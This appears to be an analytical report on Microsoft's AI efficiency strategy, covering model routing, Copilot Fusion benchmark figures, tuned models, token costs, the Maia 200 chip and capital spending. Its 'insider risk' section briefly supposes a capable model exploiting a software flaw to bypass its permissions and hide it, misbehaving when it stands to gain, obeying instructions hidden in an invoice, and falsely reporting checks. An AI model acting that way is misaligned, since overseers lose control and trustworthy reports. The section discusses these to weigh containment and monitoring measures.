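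A calibrated score allows finer decisions about when to call the large model. If the large model is wrong 1% of the time, it is worth calling when the expected savings from fewer errors exceed its $0.60 fee. If an error costs $5, the company should call it when the small model's answer has more than a 13% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $200, the threshold is 1.3%. This assumes that the scores are calibrated on the company's own documents. If answers with a score of 99% are right only 95% of the time, the company will accept four more errors per 100 than it planned, and a dashboard based on those scores will not show them.

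Companies can also use the same model to grade their evals. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) describes how the model returns a probability for each possible answer to questions such as whether an agent followed a policy. This should make evals cheaper. But if the model also checks answers in production, it will probably miss the same errors in the evals, so companies need people, or at least a different model, to grade a sample.

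### GitHub Copilot Fusion

GitHub Copilot Fusion applies these ideas to programming, and there is more public evidence on it than on Microsoft's other routing products. GitHub made it generally available on 28 October. According to GitHub (2026), the software handles each request in one of three ways. One model may do the whole job. In a cascade, an efficient model tries first, and a stronger one starts over if the result fails a quality check. In a critique, one model writes a draft, a second reviews it, and the first then revises it.

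GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, which describes the preview version, adds that the reviewer came from a different model family and couldn't change the code. Using a different family makes sense because models with similar training are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Some of the saving comes from correcting a habit. In GitHub's announcement, an AT&T engineer says developers used to choose a powerful model for a complex task and then forget to switch back. A team that already chose its models carefully would save less.

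Nadella said on the October call that Fusion was "up to 40% faster", in addition to the saving of up to 77%. He didn't say which model he was comparing it with or on what tasks, and later in the call he put the saving at 75% and the speed gain at 45%.

GitHub compared the preview version of Copilot Fusion with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three sets of programming tasks. GitHub (2026) later reported results from a public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) gives independent results from a coding agent index that averages scores on three benchmarks. Fusion scored 60 at $5.59 a task, while Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Opus 5.5 scored 62 at $11.42. In December, Fusion came first on a revised version of the index, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix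 (凤凰网) in *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026).

| Test | Compared with | Cost | Quality | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 (preview version) | Opus 5 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher | GitHub |
| DeepSWE (preview version) | Opus 5 | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower | GitHub |
| CheckpointBench (preview version) | Opus 5 | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower | GitHub |
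| Coding agent index, October | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 51% lower | 2 points lower | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Opus 5.5 | 57% lower | 5.4 points higher | Public leaderboard, via GitHub |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | Fable 5.2 | 88% lower | 5.4 points higher | Public leaderboard, via GitHub |
| Coding agent index, December | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 67% lower | Higher | Artificial Analysis, via 凤凰网 |

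The saving depends heavily on which model Fusion is compared with. It is much larger against Anthropic's Fable 5.2 than against Opus 5.5, because Fable is more expensive. Only the comparison with Fable shows a saving of more than 77%, and GitHub published it nearly three weeks after Nadella spoke.

His 77% may include a discount. GitHub is temporarily taking 30% off model costs for paying customers who use Fusion, and a 67% saving followed by a 30% discount comes to 77%. The match could be a coincidence, but if the figure does include the discount, part of the saving will end with the promotion. Artificial Analysis uses the models' standard prices, so its figures exclude the discount but won't match what a subscriber pays.

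GitHub's own tests make the preview version look somewhat better than it is, because the figures are for the best configuration GitHub found after repeatedly refining the system on the same three benchmarks. The costs are also estimates. The saving was smallest on DeepSWE, which GitHub describes as more demanding than TerminalBench. A cascade would produce that pattern, because it sends harder tasks to the expensive model more often.

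Still, the independent October result favors Fusion. If we treat the index score as a rough success rate, Fusion cost about $9.30 per success and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 about $18.40. If we add the cost of review to each attempt, as in the earlier formula, Claude Code becomes cheaper only when a review costs more than about $169.

Devin Fusion, a similar system from the AI company Cognition, was a closer rival, scoring 62 at $8.00 a task. It becomes cheaper than Copilot Fusion once a review costs more than about $67, or 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A large change to a program could plausibly take that long to review. Customers can therefore get most of the benefit of combining models without buying from Microsoft.

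Fusion led narrowly in December, scoring 60 against 59 for a Google agent running Gemini 4 Neon and 58 for Claude Code with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis explains that the index weights its three benchmarks equally and that only 66 of the tasks come from Terminal-Bench. Solving two more Terminal-Bench tasks would therefore raise the index by a point. GitHub has published an analysis of how much scores on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench vary from run to run.

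Terminal-Bench was also the only one of the three benchmarks on which Fusion came first. In October, Fusion was five points behind Claude Code on FrontierCode. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), FrontierCode grades whether the people who maintain a program would accept a change to it, so it comes closest of the three to measuring an outcome in Nadella's sense.

Research from outside Microsoft supports the general approach. *ToolOrchestra*, by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, describes a small model that directs other models and tools. The model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 35.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On FRAMES, a test of questions that require facts from several sources, it cost about 30% as much as GPT-5. GPT-5 is now old, so these results are weak evidence of the saving against current models.

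Savings may be smaller in daily use than on benchmarks. In July, Microsoft said its security system had matched a much larger model on the CyberGym benchmark at half the cost. In October, it reported that its small security model powered over 40% of the scans in its code scanner, at 18% lower cost per scan. The two comparisons probably have different baselines, but the 18% figure comes from a working product.

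### Tuned models and Unilever's trade claims

A company can train a small model to handle more of the hard cases instead of sending them to a larger one. Unilever did this for trade claims, in which a retailer typically asks a manufacturer for money it is owed for a promotion. Nadella writes that Unilever and a Microsoft team started with a frontier model while they created a benchmark and gathered traces and data on claims. They then tuned open-weight models until these did about as well as the frontier model on the benchmark, at "a fraction of the cost".

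Nadella gave investors a slightly different account in October, saying that Unilever had used one of Microsoft's own MAI models, though it may have tuned several. The difference affects what Unilever pays and how freely it can move the model elsewhere.

Nadella does not give the number of claims, the accuracy or the cost per claim in either account, so "a fraction" could mean a half or a fiftieth. He also leaves out the cost of building the system. Nellis reported for Reuters in July that tailoring a mix of models is expensive and delays a company's return. Microsoft was putting $2.5 billion into a new business, Microsoft Frontier Company, to help customers do this, and Unilever was among the first clients.

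Suppose a tuned model costs $300,000 to build and test and saves $0.50 a claim. The company must process 600,000 claims to recover the money. A multinational may do that fairly quickly, but a regional distributor with 20,000 claims a year would need 30 years. Nadella has a fair point that trade claims don't get more complicated whenever a new frontier model comes out, so a tuned model can stay useful after newer models outrank it. But promotions and paperwork change, so the company will have to pay for more testing.

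Nadella also described Unilever's system to investors as "touchless". If no person looks at the claims, errors are more likely to go unnoticed, and many trade claims must be worth more than $14. Comparable results on a benchmark are reassuring only if the benchmark includes enough of the rare, expensive mistakes. Unilever should also keep some claims out of the tuning, since a model can improve on a particular benchmark without improving as much at the job.

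Tuned models can beat larger ones. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building arm, quotes a customer that tuned a small coding model on its past fixes for violations of MISRA, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software. In 44% of the cases where a frontier model's fix had needed human rework, the tuned model produced a ready-to-use fix at less than a tenth of the cost.

This is impressive, but the comparison covers only cases the frontier models had got wrong. Suppose the frontier models solved 80 of 100 cases. The tuned model would solve about nine of the other 20, but if it solved only 60 of the first 80, its total would be about 69. Together, the models could solve about 89. Before replacing the frontier models, the customer would need to know how the tuned model does on the cases they already solve.

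### Are office tasks saturated?

Routing and tuning save the most when small models can already do most of the work, which Nadella believes is increasingly the case. He calls many business tasks saturated and writes that for much everyday office work "the models are already plenty capable".

Microsoft's products offer some support. The Stack reported that for some Excel Copilot prompts, Microsoft uses a tuned model of its own that matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is ten times as cost-efficient. But Microsoft can choose the prompts its model handles well, so the result may not apply to other prompts. If office work is saturated, that happened recently. In the UK trade department's small test in late 2024, staff who used Copilot to make slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy.

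A better test is whether models can do simple things every time. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, which looks like saturation. If its errors occur at random, it will get five answers in a row right only about 86% of the time.

Small error rates matter more in a long job. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, a 20-step workflow would finish without an error only 54% of the time. A better model that raised the success rate of each step to 99.5% would increase that to 90%. On a chart of single answers, the improvement would be only 2.5 percentage points, so a manager could easily conclude that the task was saturated.

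Nadella's advice to optimise for reliability is better than his claim. A larger model is one way to improve reliability, but an automatic check, better context or a second attempt may cost less. Errors that build up over a workflow are therefore a stronger reason to distrust single-try scores than to avoid cheap models.

A company can also wrongly conclude that a small model does a task as well as a frontier model because both score near the top of an eval. If both score 98% on 200 cases, their true error rates may still be very different. A model with a 2% error rate makes twice as many mistakes as one with a 1% error rate, but a company would need to test each model on roughly 2,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

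Models are not interchangeable on difficult tasks. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall had widened from 3 points to 12 on its general intelligence index. It had just replaced much of the index, so the change may reflect harder or more private tests rather than slower progress by open-weight developers. Either way, a company that replaces a frontier model with an open-weight one loses a lot of general ability. That may not matter for trade claims, but the replacement will probably perform worse on cases unlike those it was tuned on.

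Nadella is probably right about single, well-defined steps, where a person or a program can quickly check the result. His claim is much less convincing for long, unsupervised workflows, which Microsoft hopes to sell next. Microsoft's customers also seem willing to pay for better models, since Hood linked the higher token prices from July to September to high-quality models.

### Does a smaller model reduce insider risk?

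Nadella's second reason to avoid unnecessary capability is the "insider risk" of using a very capable model that isn't aligned, meaning one that doesn't reliably act as its developers and users intend.

The damage an insider can do depends on access as well as capability, and choosing a smaller model changes only capability. Suppose an agent can pay invoices of up to $50,000. Even a less capable model could send $50,000 to the wrong bank account. Lowering the limit to $1,000 reduces the largest possible mistaken payment by 98%, whichever model the company uses.

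Nadella's argument is sound for complicated kinds of harm, where capability matters more. Unlike a model that can barely read an invoice, a very capable one might find a flaw in the company's software, use the flaw to get around its own permissions and conceal what it had done.

But his method still uses the frontier model. The first step runs the most capable model on the company's real data, before anybody fully understands the task. The fourth sends it the difficult and high-stakes cases. If harmful behaviour occurs at random, giving the frontier model a fifth of the tasks should reduce the number of incidents by about 80%. If the model misbehaves only when it has something to gain, the reduction could be much smaller, because it still gets the unusual and valuable tasks.

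Constantin reported that Nadella no longer expects alignment to come with scale. That is a reason to worry about large models, but small ones aren't necessarily aligned either. A weaker model may be easier to mislead with instructions hidden in an invoice. If a company tunes it on a frontier model's traces, it may also pick up bad habits from them, such as reporting a check it never ran.

A company that uses more models also has to vet more of them. GitHub lets administrators exclude particular models from Fusion, but the company still has to decide which ones.

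Microsoft's security strategy relies less on small models than the essay might suggest. On the October call, Nadella said the company's approach was to "separate intelligence from authority", with permissions, monitoring and containment outside the model. Its security product Perception gives an agent only the access it needs for each task. These controls are useful with a model of any size, and using a frontier model with them is safer than using a small model without them.

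Decision engines are the best case for Nadella's argument, because they can only choose from the options they are given. A claims model that can only answer "pay", "reject" or "refer" can't email out the customer database. It can still choose badly, and if its score determines which claims get a closer look, a fraudster only has to make a false claim look routine to avoid scrutiny.

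## Lowering the cost of a token

Choosing a smaller model reduces the computing a task needs. Microsoft can also make each token cheaper to produce, whichever model a customer picks. In physical terms, this is most of the efficiency Nadella promises. In his January post on the company's results, he called "tokens per watt and per dollar" the key metric Microsoft was optimising.

The cost of a token depends on what the equipment costs to run and how much work it does:

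*Cost per token = hourly cost of chips, buildings, power and staff / tokens actually served per hour*

Suppose an accelerator (a chip built for AI work) costs $3 an hour and can produce 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. If it's busy half the time, it serves 1.8 million tokens an hour, and each million costs $1.67. At 80% utilisation, a million tokens cost $1.04. Higher utilisation cuts the cost per token by more than a third without a better chip, because an idle accelerator costs nearly as much as a busy one.

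The rest of this section uses an invented breakdown of the $3:

| Part of the hourly cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and networking | $2.10 | 70% |
| Power and cooling | $0.45 | 15% |
| Building | $0.30 | 10% |
| Staff and maintenance | $0.15 | 5% |

### Sharing each trip to memory

A chip that generates text often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft engineers about the company's own AI chip, describes two stages of inference, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's weights (its trained parameters) from memory, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier in the conversation to avoid recalculating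 them.

Batching means generating the next token for many users at once. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it reads a separate cache for each user.

The paper has enough detail to estimate how much this saves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, has about 14 gigabytes of weights and needs 0.94 gigabytes of cache for a conversation of 16,384 tokens. Maia 200 can read up to 7,000 gigabytes a second. At $3 an hour and full utilisation, that sets these limits:

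| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 GB | 2.2 ms | 460 | $1.80 |
| 8 | 22 GB | 3.1 ms | 2,600 | $0.32 |
| 32 | 44 GB | 6.3 ms | 5,100 | $0.16 |
| 128 | 134 GB | 19.2 ms | 6,700 | $0.13 |

Real costs would be higher, because in Microsoft's tests calculations limited by memory reached only 51–56% of the chip's peak reading speed.

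Increasing the batch from one user to eight cuts the cost of a token by more than 80%, but increasing it from 32 to 128 cuts it by only about a quarter and makes everyone wait three times as long for each token. Xu and colleagues give 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as an example of the speed a service has to achieve, so a batch of 128 would just about be acceptable. A company can therefore lower its costs by serving more users at once, until responses become too slow for them.

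Caching saves more when requests repeat the same text. The agent described earlier makes 40 calls of 10,000 tokens each. If 8,000 tokens in each call are the same instructions and documents, the server can process them once and reuse the result for the other 39 calls, which avoids reprocessing 312,000 of the 400,000 tokens.

But caches take up memory. A million-token conversation with a model of Qwen's design would need 57 gigabytes, so only three would fit on a Maia 200 alongside the weights. With three users in a batch instead of 128, most of the saving from batching would be lost. This is one reason agents with long histories cost so much to run.

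### Fewer bits per number

Engineers can also store a model's weights less precisely. Each weight usually takes 16 bits, and cutting that to 4 reduces the data the chip has to read by three-quarters. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so small groups of weights share a scaling factor, which preserves much of the accuracy.

Lower precision speeds up the arithmetic too. Maia 200 can do about 10,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, twice as many as at 8 bits. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* puts the peak at 16 bits at about 1,270 trillion and warns that teams needing that precision may have to rent more expensive GPUs.

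How much one of these methods saves depends on which others are in use. In the batching example, storing Qwen's weights at 4 bits would make the chip more than three times as fast for one user. For a batch of 128, it would make the chip only about 9% faster, because at that size the chip is mostly reading caches. To save much more, engineers would have to compress the caches as well.

Less precise numbers can also make a model's answers worse, and the extra failures can cost more than the lower precision saves. Suppose the cost of an attempt at an insurance claim falls from 60 cents to 40, but the success rate falls from 95% to 85%. If a person has to check each answer at a cost of $2, the cost per success rises from $2.74 to $2.82.

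### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's MAI models are its main attempt to get good answers from less computing. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* introduced the flagship reasoning model, which has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that parts of the network specialise and only a few are selected for each token. Lockwood's technical notes, *MAI-1*, list 512 experts, of which eight are active.

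The arithmetic for each token is therefore closer to that of a 35-billion-parameter model, but the chips must still hold all trillion parameters in memory. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so Microsoft would need at least three Maia 200 chips, even for a single user.

Batching also helps less when batches are small, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the model chose experts at random, 64 users generating a token each would need about 63% of them, and each user's share of the reading would fall by just over a third. With 1,000 users, almost every expert would be in use and each user's share would fall by about 94%. A model like this therefore suits a company such as Microsoft, which has enough traffic to keep large batches full. A customer running the same model privately may not have enough.

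Microsoft AI calls MAI-Thinking-1 the most cost-efficient model in its tier but gives no cost per token or per task. It also says the model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. That was a respectable result, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

Microsoft has published larger savings for narrower models. Besides the 89% cut in GPU costs for voice in Dynamics 365, it reported in July that MAI-Image-2.5 had reduced GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%. Pictures are now much cheaper to generate, but the UK trade department found that Copilot users were losing time making ones they didn't need.

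On the October call, Nadella redefined advancing the cost-to-outcome frontier as matching leading models within three to six months of their release "at a fraction of the training ...". He said Microsoft could then pass the savings on to customers. Training cost differs from the cost of serving a token because a developer pays it once and has to recover it over all the tokens the model serves.

Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and serves 300 trillion tokens before a better one replaces it. Training adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens, so cutting the training bill by three-quarters saves 75 cents per million. If the model serves ten times as many tokens, the same cut saves only 7.5 cents per million. Cutting training costs therefore matters most for models that are soon replaced, and a company that plans to stay three to six months behind the leaders will have to replace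 its models often.

Microsoft said it had finished pre-training its next base model, MAI-Base-2, with 4 to 12 times the training efficiency of the open-weight models it tested. Microsoft will use MAI-Base-2 in forthcoming models, so the gain is weak evidence of what Copilot costs to run today.

### Keeping the chips busy

Microsoft runs its AI products and its customers' workloads on what Nadella calls "one pool" of equipment. Suppose two services each need 100 chips for half of the day and 40 for the other half. Separately, they need 200 chips, which are busy 70% of the time on average. If their busy periods never overlap, they can share 140 chips, which are always in use. Real busy periods do overlap, since most offices in a region open at about the same time, but a company with customers on several continents and some work that can wait until night can achieve part of this saving.

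Microsoft doesn't publish its utilisation. The closest figure it publishes is throughput, the amount of work the same equipment completes. In July, Microsoft said it had increased throughput for Copilot workloads fourfold since the start of the year, and in October it reported a later rise of more than 50%. If both figures measure the same work, the same machines now do six times as much, and the cost of each unit of work has fallen by about 83%.

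That would be an extraordinary improvement, but in October Nadella listed models among its sources, along with silicon and software. Moving Copilot to a smaller model raises throughput even if the hardware is no more efficient, and it may change the answers. Growing use also absorbed much of the gain. In the April to June quarter, the gross margin of the segment that includes Microsoft 365 Copilot fell slightly, which Hood attributed to greater use of Copilot.

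In the September quarter, Microsoft's engineers found spare capacity in ordinary processors (CPUs), which agents use to run tools and search databases. The company sold that capacity too.

Microsoft also cut the time between delivery and first use of Nvidia's GB300 systems by about 20% in a single quarter in its biggest regions. This lowers the cost of a token only slightly. If a chip lasts five years and enters service after 24 days instead of 30, its working life grows by about 0.3%. But for 100,000 chips, those six days are worth about $30 million at $2.10 per chip per hour, and when customers are waiting for capacity, Microsoft also gets paid sooner.

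### Maia 200

Maia 200, which Microsoft announced in January, is the company's second AI chip and its first designed specifically for inference. It has 216 gigabytes of fast memory and a power rating of 750 watts.

Most processors have caches, which are small, fast memories whose contents are managed by the hardware. (These are different from the KV caches above.) In Maia, software manages the contents instead. This works because an AI model performs nearly the same sequence of calculations for every token, so programmers can plan when to move each piece of data. Xu and colleagues cite estimates that the extra circuits in a hardware cache add 30–35% to its area and energy use.

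They also kept the network below 20% of the system's cost. Twenty of each chip's 28 network links run directly to other chips on the same tray, so the system needs fewer switches and cables.

This design is harder to program, because experts have to control the movement of data by hand to get the best performance. The extra work is probably worthwhile for Microsoft, which can spread the cost of a few engineers over billions of requests to the same models, but it wouldn't be for a firm with a dozen chips.

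In tests, Maia 200 reached up to 99.7% of its peak speed on large 16-bit calculations. But generating tokens is usually limited by memory speed, and there the chip reached little more than half of its peak. The paper also reports 2,434 tokens a second for Qwen 2.5 7B on a single chip with long conversations, which is hard to explain. Without batching, the chip would have to read about 37,000 gigabytes a second, five times what its memory can supply. The test may have used several chips or a batch of users.

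Microsoft has made several claims about what the chip saves, and they are easy to mix up:

| Date | Claim | Compared with | What it means for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and July | Maia 200 has 30% better performance per dollar | Latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet | 23% lower cost |
| July | MAI models on Maia 200 have 40% better performance per watt | Not stated on the call | 29% less energy |
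| August | Maia 200 has 30% lower cost and uses 15% less energy | Any other AI accelerator in the fleet | 30% lower cost, 15% less energy |
| October | Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot | Not stated on the call | Up to 41% less energy |
| October | Maia 300 will deliver 40% more tokens per watt | Leading GPU-based systems | 29% less energy |

The two 30% figures are different. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*, claimed 30% more work for each dollar, which would lower the $1.67 in the first example to $1.28. Xu and colleagues claim a 30% lower cost, which would reduce it to $1.17. They attribute their figure to internal data and don't break it down. The chip's software may have improved between January and August, but Nadella was still using the smaller claim in July.

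Microsoft's comparisons with rivals are also limited. At launch, Microsoft claimed that Maia had three times the 4-bit performance of Amazon's Trainium 3. The German technology site heise online, in *Microsoft Azure*, called that comparison imprecise because Trainium 3 is mainly for training. Xu and colleagues say Maia outperforms comparable GPUs on matrix multiplication, but they "consciously refrain from a direct comparison", so readers can't check how large the advantage is.

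Even a large saving on Maia has a modest effect while most of the work runs on other chips. If Maia served a fifth of Microsoft's tokens at 23% lower cost, the average cost per token would fall by less than 5%. Microsoft hasn't disclosed Maia's share, and it is still buying heavily from Nvidia and AMD.

### What 40% better performance per watt is worth

The 40% improvement claimed in July would lower the total cost in the example by only about 4%, from $1.67 to $1.60 per million tokens. A chip that does 40% more work with the same energy uses 29% less energy for each token (1 – 1/1.4), and power is 15% of the cost.

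Nadella said Microsoft was designing the models and the chip together and was "seeing 40% better performance per watt when running MAI models on Maia 200", but the baseline is unclear. He could have been comparing Maia with a GPU running the same models, which would show that the chip is efficient, or MAI models with other models on the same chip, which would show that the models are. It's also unclear which equipment he counted. When Maia 200 launched, heise online couldn't tell whether its 750 watts included the memory and network ports, and a data centre also has to power the cooling.

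The improvement is worth far more where electricity is the limit. A site with 100 megawatts could run 50,000 accelerators if each used 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If new chips worked at the same speed with 40% better performance per watt, the site could run 70,000 and serve 40% more tokens.

| Per hour, at 50% utilisation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 50,000 | 70,000 |
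| Tokens served | 90 billion | 126 billion |
| Total cost | $150,000 | $195,000 |
| Revenue at $3 per million tokens | $270,000 | $378,000 |
| Profit | $120,000 | $183,000 |

This assumes the building has room for the extra chips, so the building's cost and the power bill stay the same. The cost per token then falls by about 7%, but profit rises by more than half. Microsoft has good reason to put watts first in its favourite metric while demand exceeds its capacity.

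### Memory, power and construction

Other costs are rising. Hood said in July that higher component prices had added to Microsoft's capital spending, and in October she singled out memory and storage. She expects these prices to keep adding to capital spending in the first half of 2027.

A memory shortage is a particular problem because larger batches, longer conversations and models with hundreds of experts all need more memory. Suppose memory accounts for 30% of the $2.10 that hardware costs in the example. If its price doubles, the accelerator costs $3.63 an hour and a million tokens cost $2.02 at 50% utilisation, up 21%. A chip with 30% better performance per dollar would bring that down to $1.55, only 7% below the original $1.67. Higher memory prices affect Maia 200 too, since it uses six stacks of the same kind of high-speed memory as leading GPUs.

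The increase applies only to new equipment. Microsoft has already paid for the chips it installed last year, so its average cost will rise gradually as it adds chips and replaces old ones.

Electricity and construction have a smaller direct effect. In the example, a 20% rise in the price of power adds 3% to the cost of a token, and a 20% rise in the cost of the building adds 2%. Microsoft gave investors no figure for either on its July or October calls. Delays may matter more than prices. Some outside suppliers were late delivering capacity that Microsoft expected by September, and some contracts to rent GPUs have slipped into 2027. Hood also pointed to prices on the spot market, where companies buy capacity at short notice, as evidence of the shortage.

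A reported cost can fall without any machine working better. From July, Microsoft assumes that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15, which cuts the annual depreciation on a new building by 40%. If depreciation made up the whole building cost in the example, the change would cut the cost of a token by 4%, as much as 40% better performance per watt does. The longer life may well be realistic, and Hood expects it to add very little to this fiscal year's profit.

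### Who gets the savings

Nadella promises to lower Microsoft's costs, not necessarily its prices. Open Magazine summarised the plan as reducing the cost of *delivering* AI services. While capacity is short, Microsoft has little reason to pass all of the savings on to customers.

Hood has been fairly open with investors about this. When an analyst asked in July how Microsoft would cope with expensive components, she said it was selling much of the new capacity under newer contracts and that "we're able to have the pricing reflect it". Later on the call, she called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity". Three months later, Nadella presented cheaper models as a way to pass savings on to customers. Microsoft can do some of both, but keeping more of the savings as margin leaves less for customers.

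GitHub Copilot's growing use had been reducing Microsoft's margins, which then improved during the June quarter when Microsoft began charging for usage. Microsoft attributed the improvement to the new pricing, but an investor who saw only the better margin might have attributed it to efficiency.

Customers have received some benefits in other forms. Microsoft cut Copilot's response time by 25% in the June quarter and has added features to the subscription. Three million people used its small coding model in GitHub Copilot in one month, and Nadella said this helped them get more from their credits. The cheaper model lowers those users' bills for the same work if its code is as good. But Microsoft's revenue per token from July to September was higher than it had expected, so there is little sign of a general price cut.

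Microsoft's accounts don't show how it divides the savings between itself and its customers. A supplier that charges $3 for tokens costing $1 has the same gross margin, 67%, as one that charges $1.50 for tokens costing 50 cents. The second supplier's customers pay half as much, but an outsider who sees only the margin can't tell the two apart. An outsider would also need Microsoft's hourly costs and utilisation, and the number of tokens it serves with each model.

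Without any of this, a customer could still learn part of the answer by running the same few hundred tasks through Copilot every quarter and recording the bill and the number of correct results. If the cost of a correct result doesn't fall, Microsoft's more efficient data centres haven't yet made that customer's AI cheaper.

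## How much capacity to build, and for whom

Microsoft has to order chips and buildings long before it knows how many tokens customers will want. Nadella bases his confidence in the long-term returns on demand, efficiency and discipline about what to build.

He is right only if customers really want the capacity and keep wanting it until the equipment has paid for itself. Microsoft must also keep enough of the revenue, even after passing on the savings it has promised. If one large customer leaves, others must be able to use the equipment it no longer needs. There is good evidence that demand is strong now, but much less about how long it will last.

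### What Microsoft is spending

Microsoft's capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips) was about $145 billion in fiscal 2026 and has risen since.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure, including finance leases |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion |
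| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | Over $50 billion |

Press reports gave two different figures for Microsoft's capital spending in the latest quarter. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reported $45.2 billion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩* (2026), also gave a cash figure of $39.4 billion. The larger figure includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases made with a loan. *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call by the research company AlphaSense, lists $7.4 billion of these leases. Cash spending and leases add up to $46.8 billion, which is $1.6 billion more than the reported total, probably because Microsoft often pays for equipment in a different quarter from the one in which it records the purchase.

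The growth rate depends heavily on whether leases are counted. Cash spending more than doubled in a year, but the total including leases rose by only 30%, because leases were a larger share of that total a year earlier.

Microsoft's spending forecast for calendar 2026 has also fallen twice, with no sign that the company wants less capacity. In April, Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion, 61% more than in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). About $25 billion of that came from higher prices for memory and other components, without which spending would have grown by about 40%.

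In July, Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast to $175 billion because it now assumes that buildings will last longer. This makes more of its leases operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure even though it still has to pay the rent. Under one common test, a lease is a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's life. A 15-year lease on a building assumed to last 15 years meets that test, but if the building is assumed to last 25 years, the lease covers only 60% of its life and doesn't.

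The October spending forecast was lower, at about $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Those delays also explain why spending in the September quarter fell below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion, a shortfall Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Hood expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrives, so the lower forecast is not evidence of the discipline Nadella promises.

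For all of fiscal 2027, Hood has said only that capital expenditure will grow. If the second half merely matches the first, the total will pass $190 billion, about 30% more than in fiscal 2026.

### How long a chip earns money

When Microsoft buys a chip, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chip and deducts a share from its profit each year. This yearly charge is called depreciation. For a $30,000 accelerator, the charge is $5,000 a year if the chip lasts six years and $10,000 a year if it lasts three.

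Suppose the accelerator earns $8,000 a year after power and other running costs:

| | Lasts six years | Lasts three years | Lasts six years, but earnings fall 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| First-year profit or loss | $3,000 | –$2,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit or loss over its life | $18,000 | –$6,000 | –$3,700 |

In the last column, the chip loses money because better chips and cheaper models push down what customers will pay for its work, even though it never breaks down. It still makes a profit in each of its first two years, so the accounts would look healthy until the third. Microsoft has bought most of its AI equipment recently, so today's margins can't show how long the equipment will go on earning.

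The owner breaks even if the chip's earnings fall by about 19% a year. So far, scarcity has protected Microsoft from falls like this, and better software has let old chips produce more tokens. But Nadella also promises customers cheaper AI. If the price of a token falls by 25% a year, an old chip has to produce a third more tokens every year to earn the same revenue.

On the July earnings call, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked how the expected return on today's spending compared with a year earlier. Hood gave no rate of return, but said that her method hadn't changed and that she was more confident in the size of the market and in Microsoft's ways of improving its margins.

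We can roughly estimate the return on Microsoft's capital spending from the October results. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft Cloud's operating income grew by 24% and was 53% of revenue. That implies an increase of about $26 billion a year, or 18% of Microsoft's capital spending in fiscal 2026. This is a good return before tax, but the estimate could be too low because some of the equipment wasn't in use yet, or too high because some of the extra profit came from ordinary software that needs few new chips.

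The estimate is also very sensitive to how long chips last. Suppose two-thirds of the $145 billion went on chips and similar equipment, and Microsoft depreciates them over six years. If they last only three, depreciation rises by about $16 billion a year and the return falls from 18% to 7%. Nadella's confidence in the letter therefore depends heavily on the six-year assumption, which nobody can check for several years.

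### Profit and cash

Free cash flow is a business's cash from operations minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. Microsoft's was $19.6 billion in the June quarter and $18.6 billion in the September quarter. The September figure was roughly 25% lower than a year earlier, even though cash from operations had grown by 29% to $58 billion.

It would have been lower still if Microsoft had bought the equipment it leased. Subtracting the $7.4 billion of finance leases leaves $11.2 billion, only slightly more than the $10.2 billion Microsoft returned to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share repurchases.

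In August, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected Microsoft to have net income of $146.2 billion and free cash flow of $27.2 billion in fiscal 2027, or about 19 cents in cash for each dollar of profit. A gap like this between profit and cash is normal for a company that is building quickly, because it pays for equipment now and records most of the cost as an expense in later years. The cash will come later if the equipment earns what Microsoft expects.

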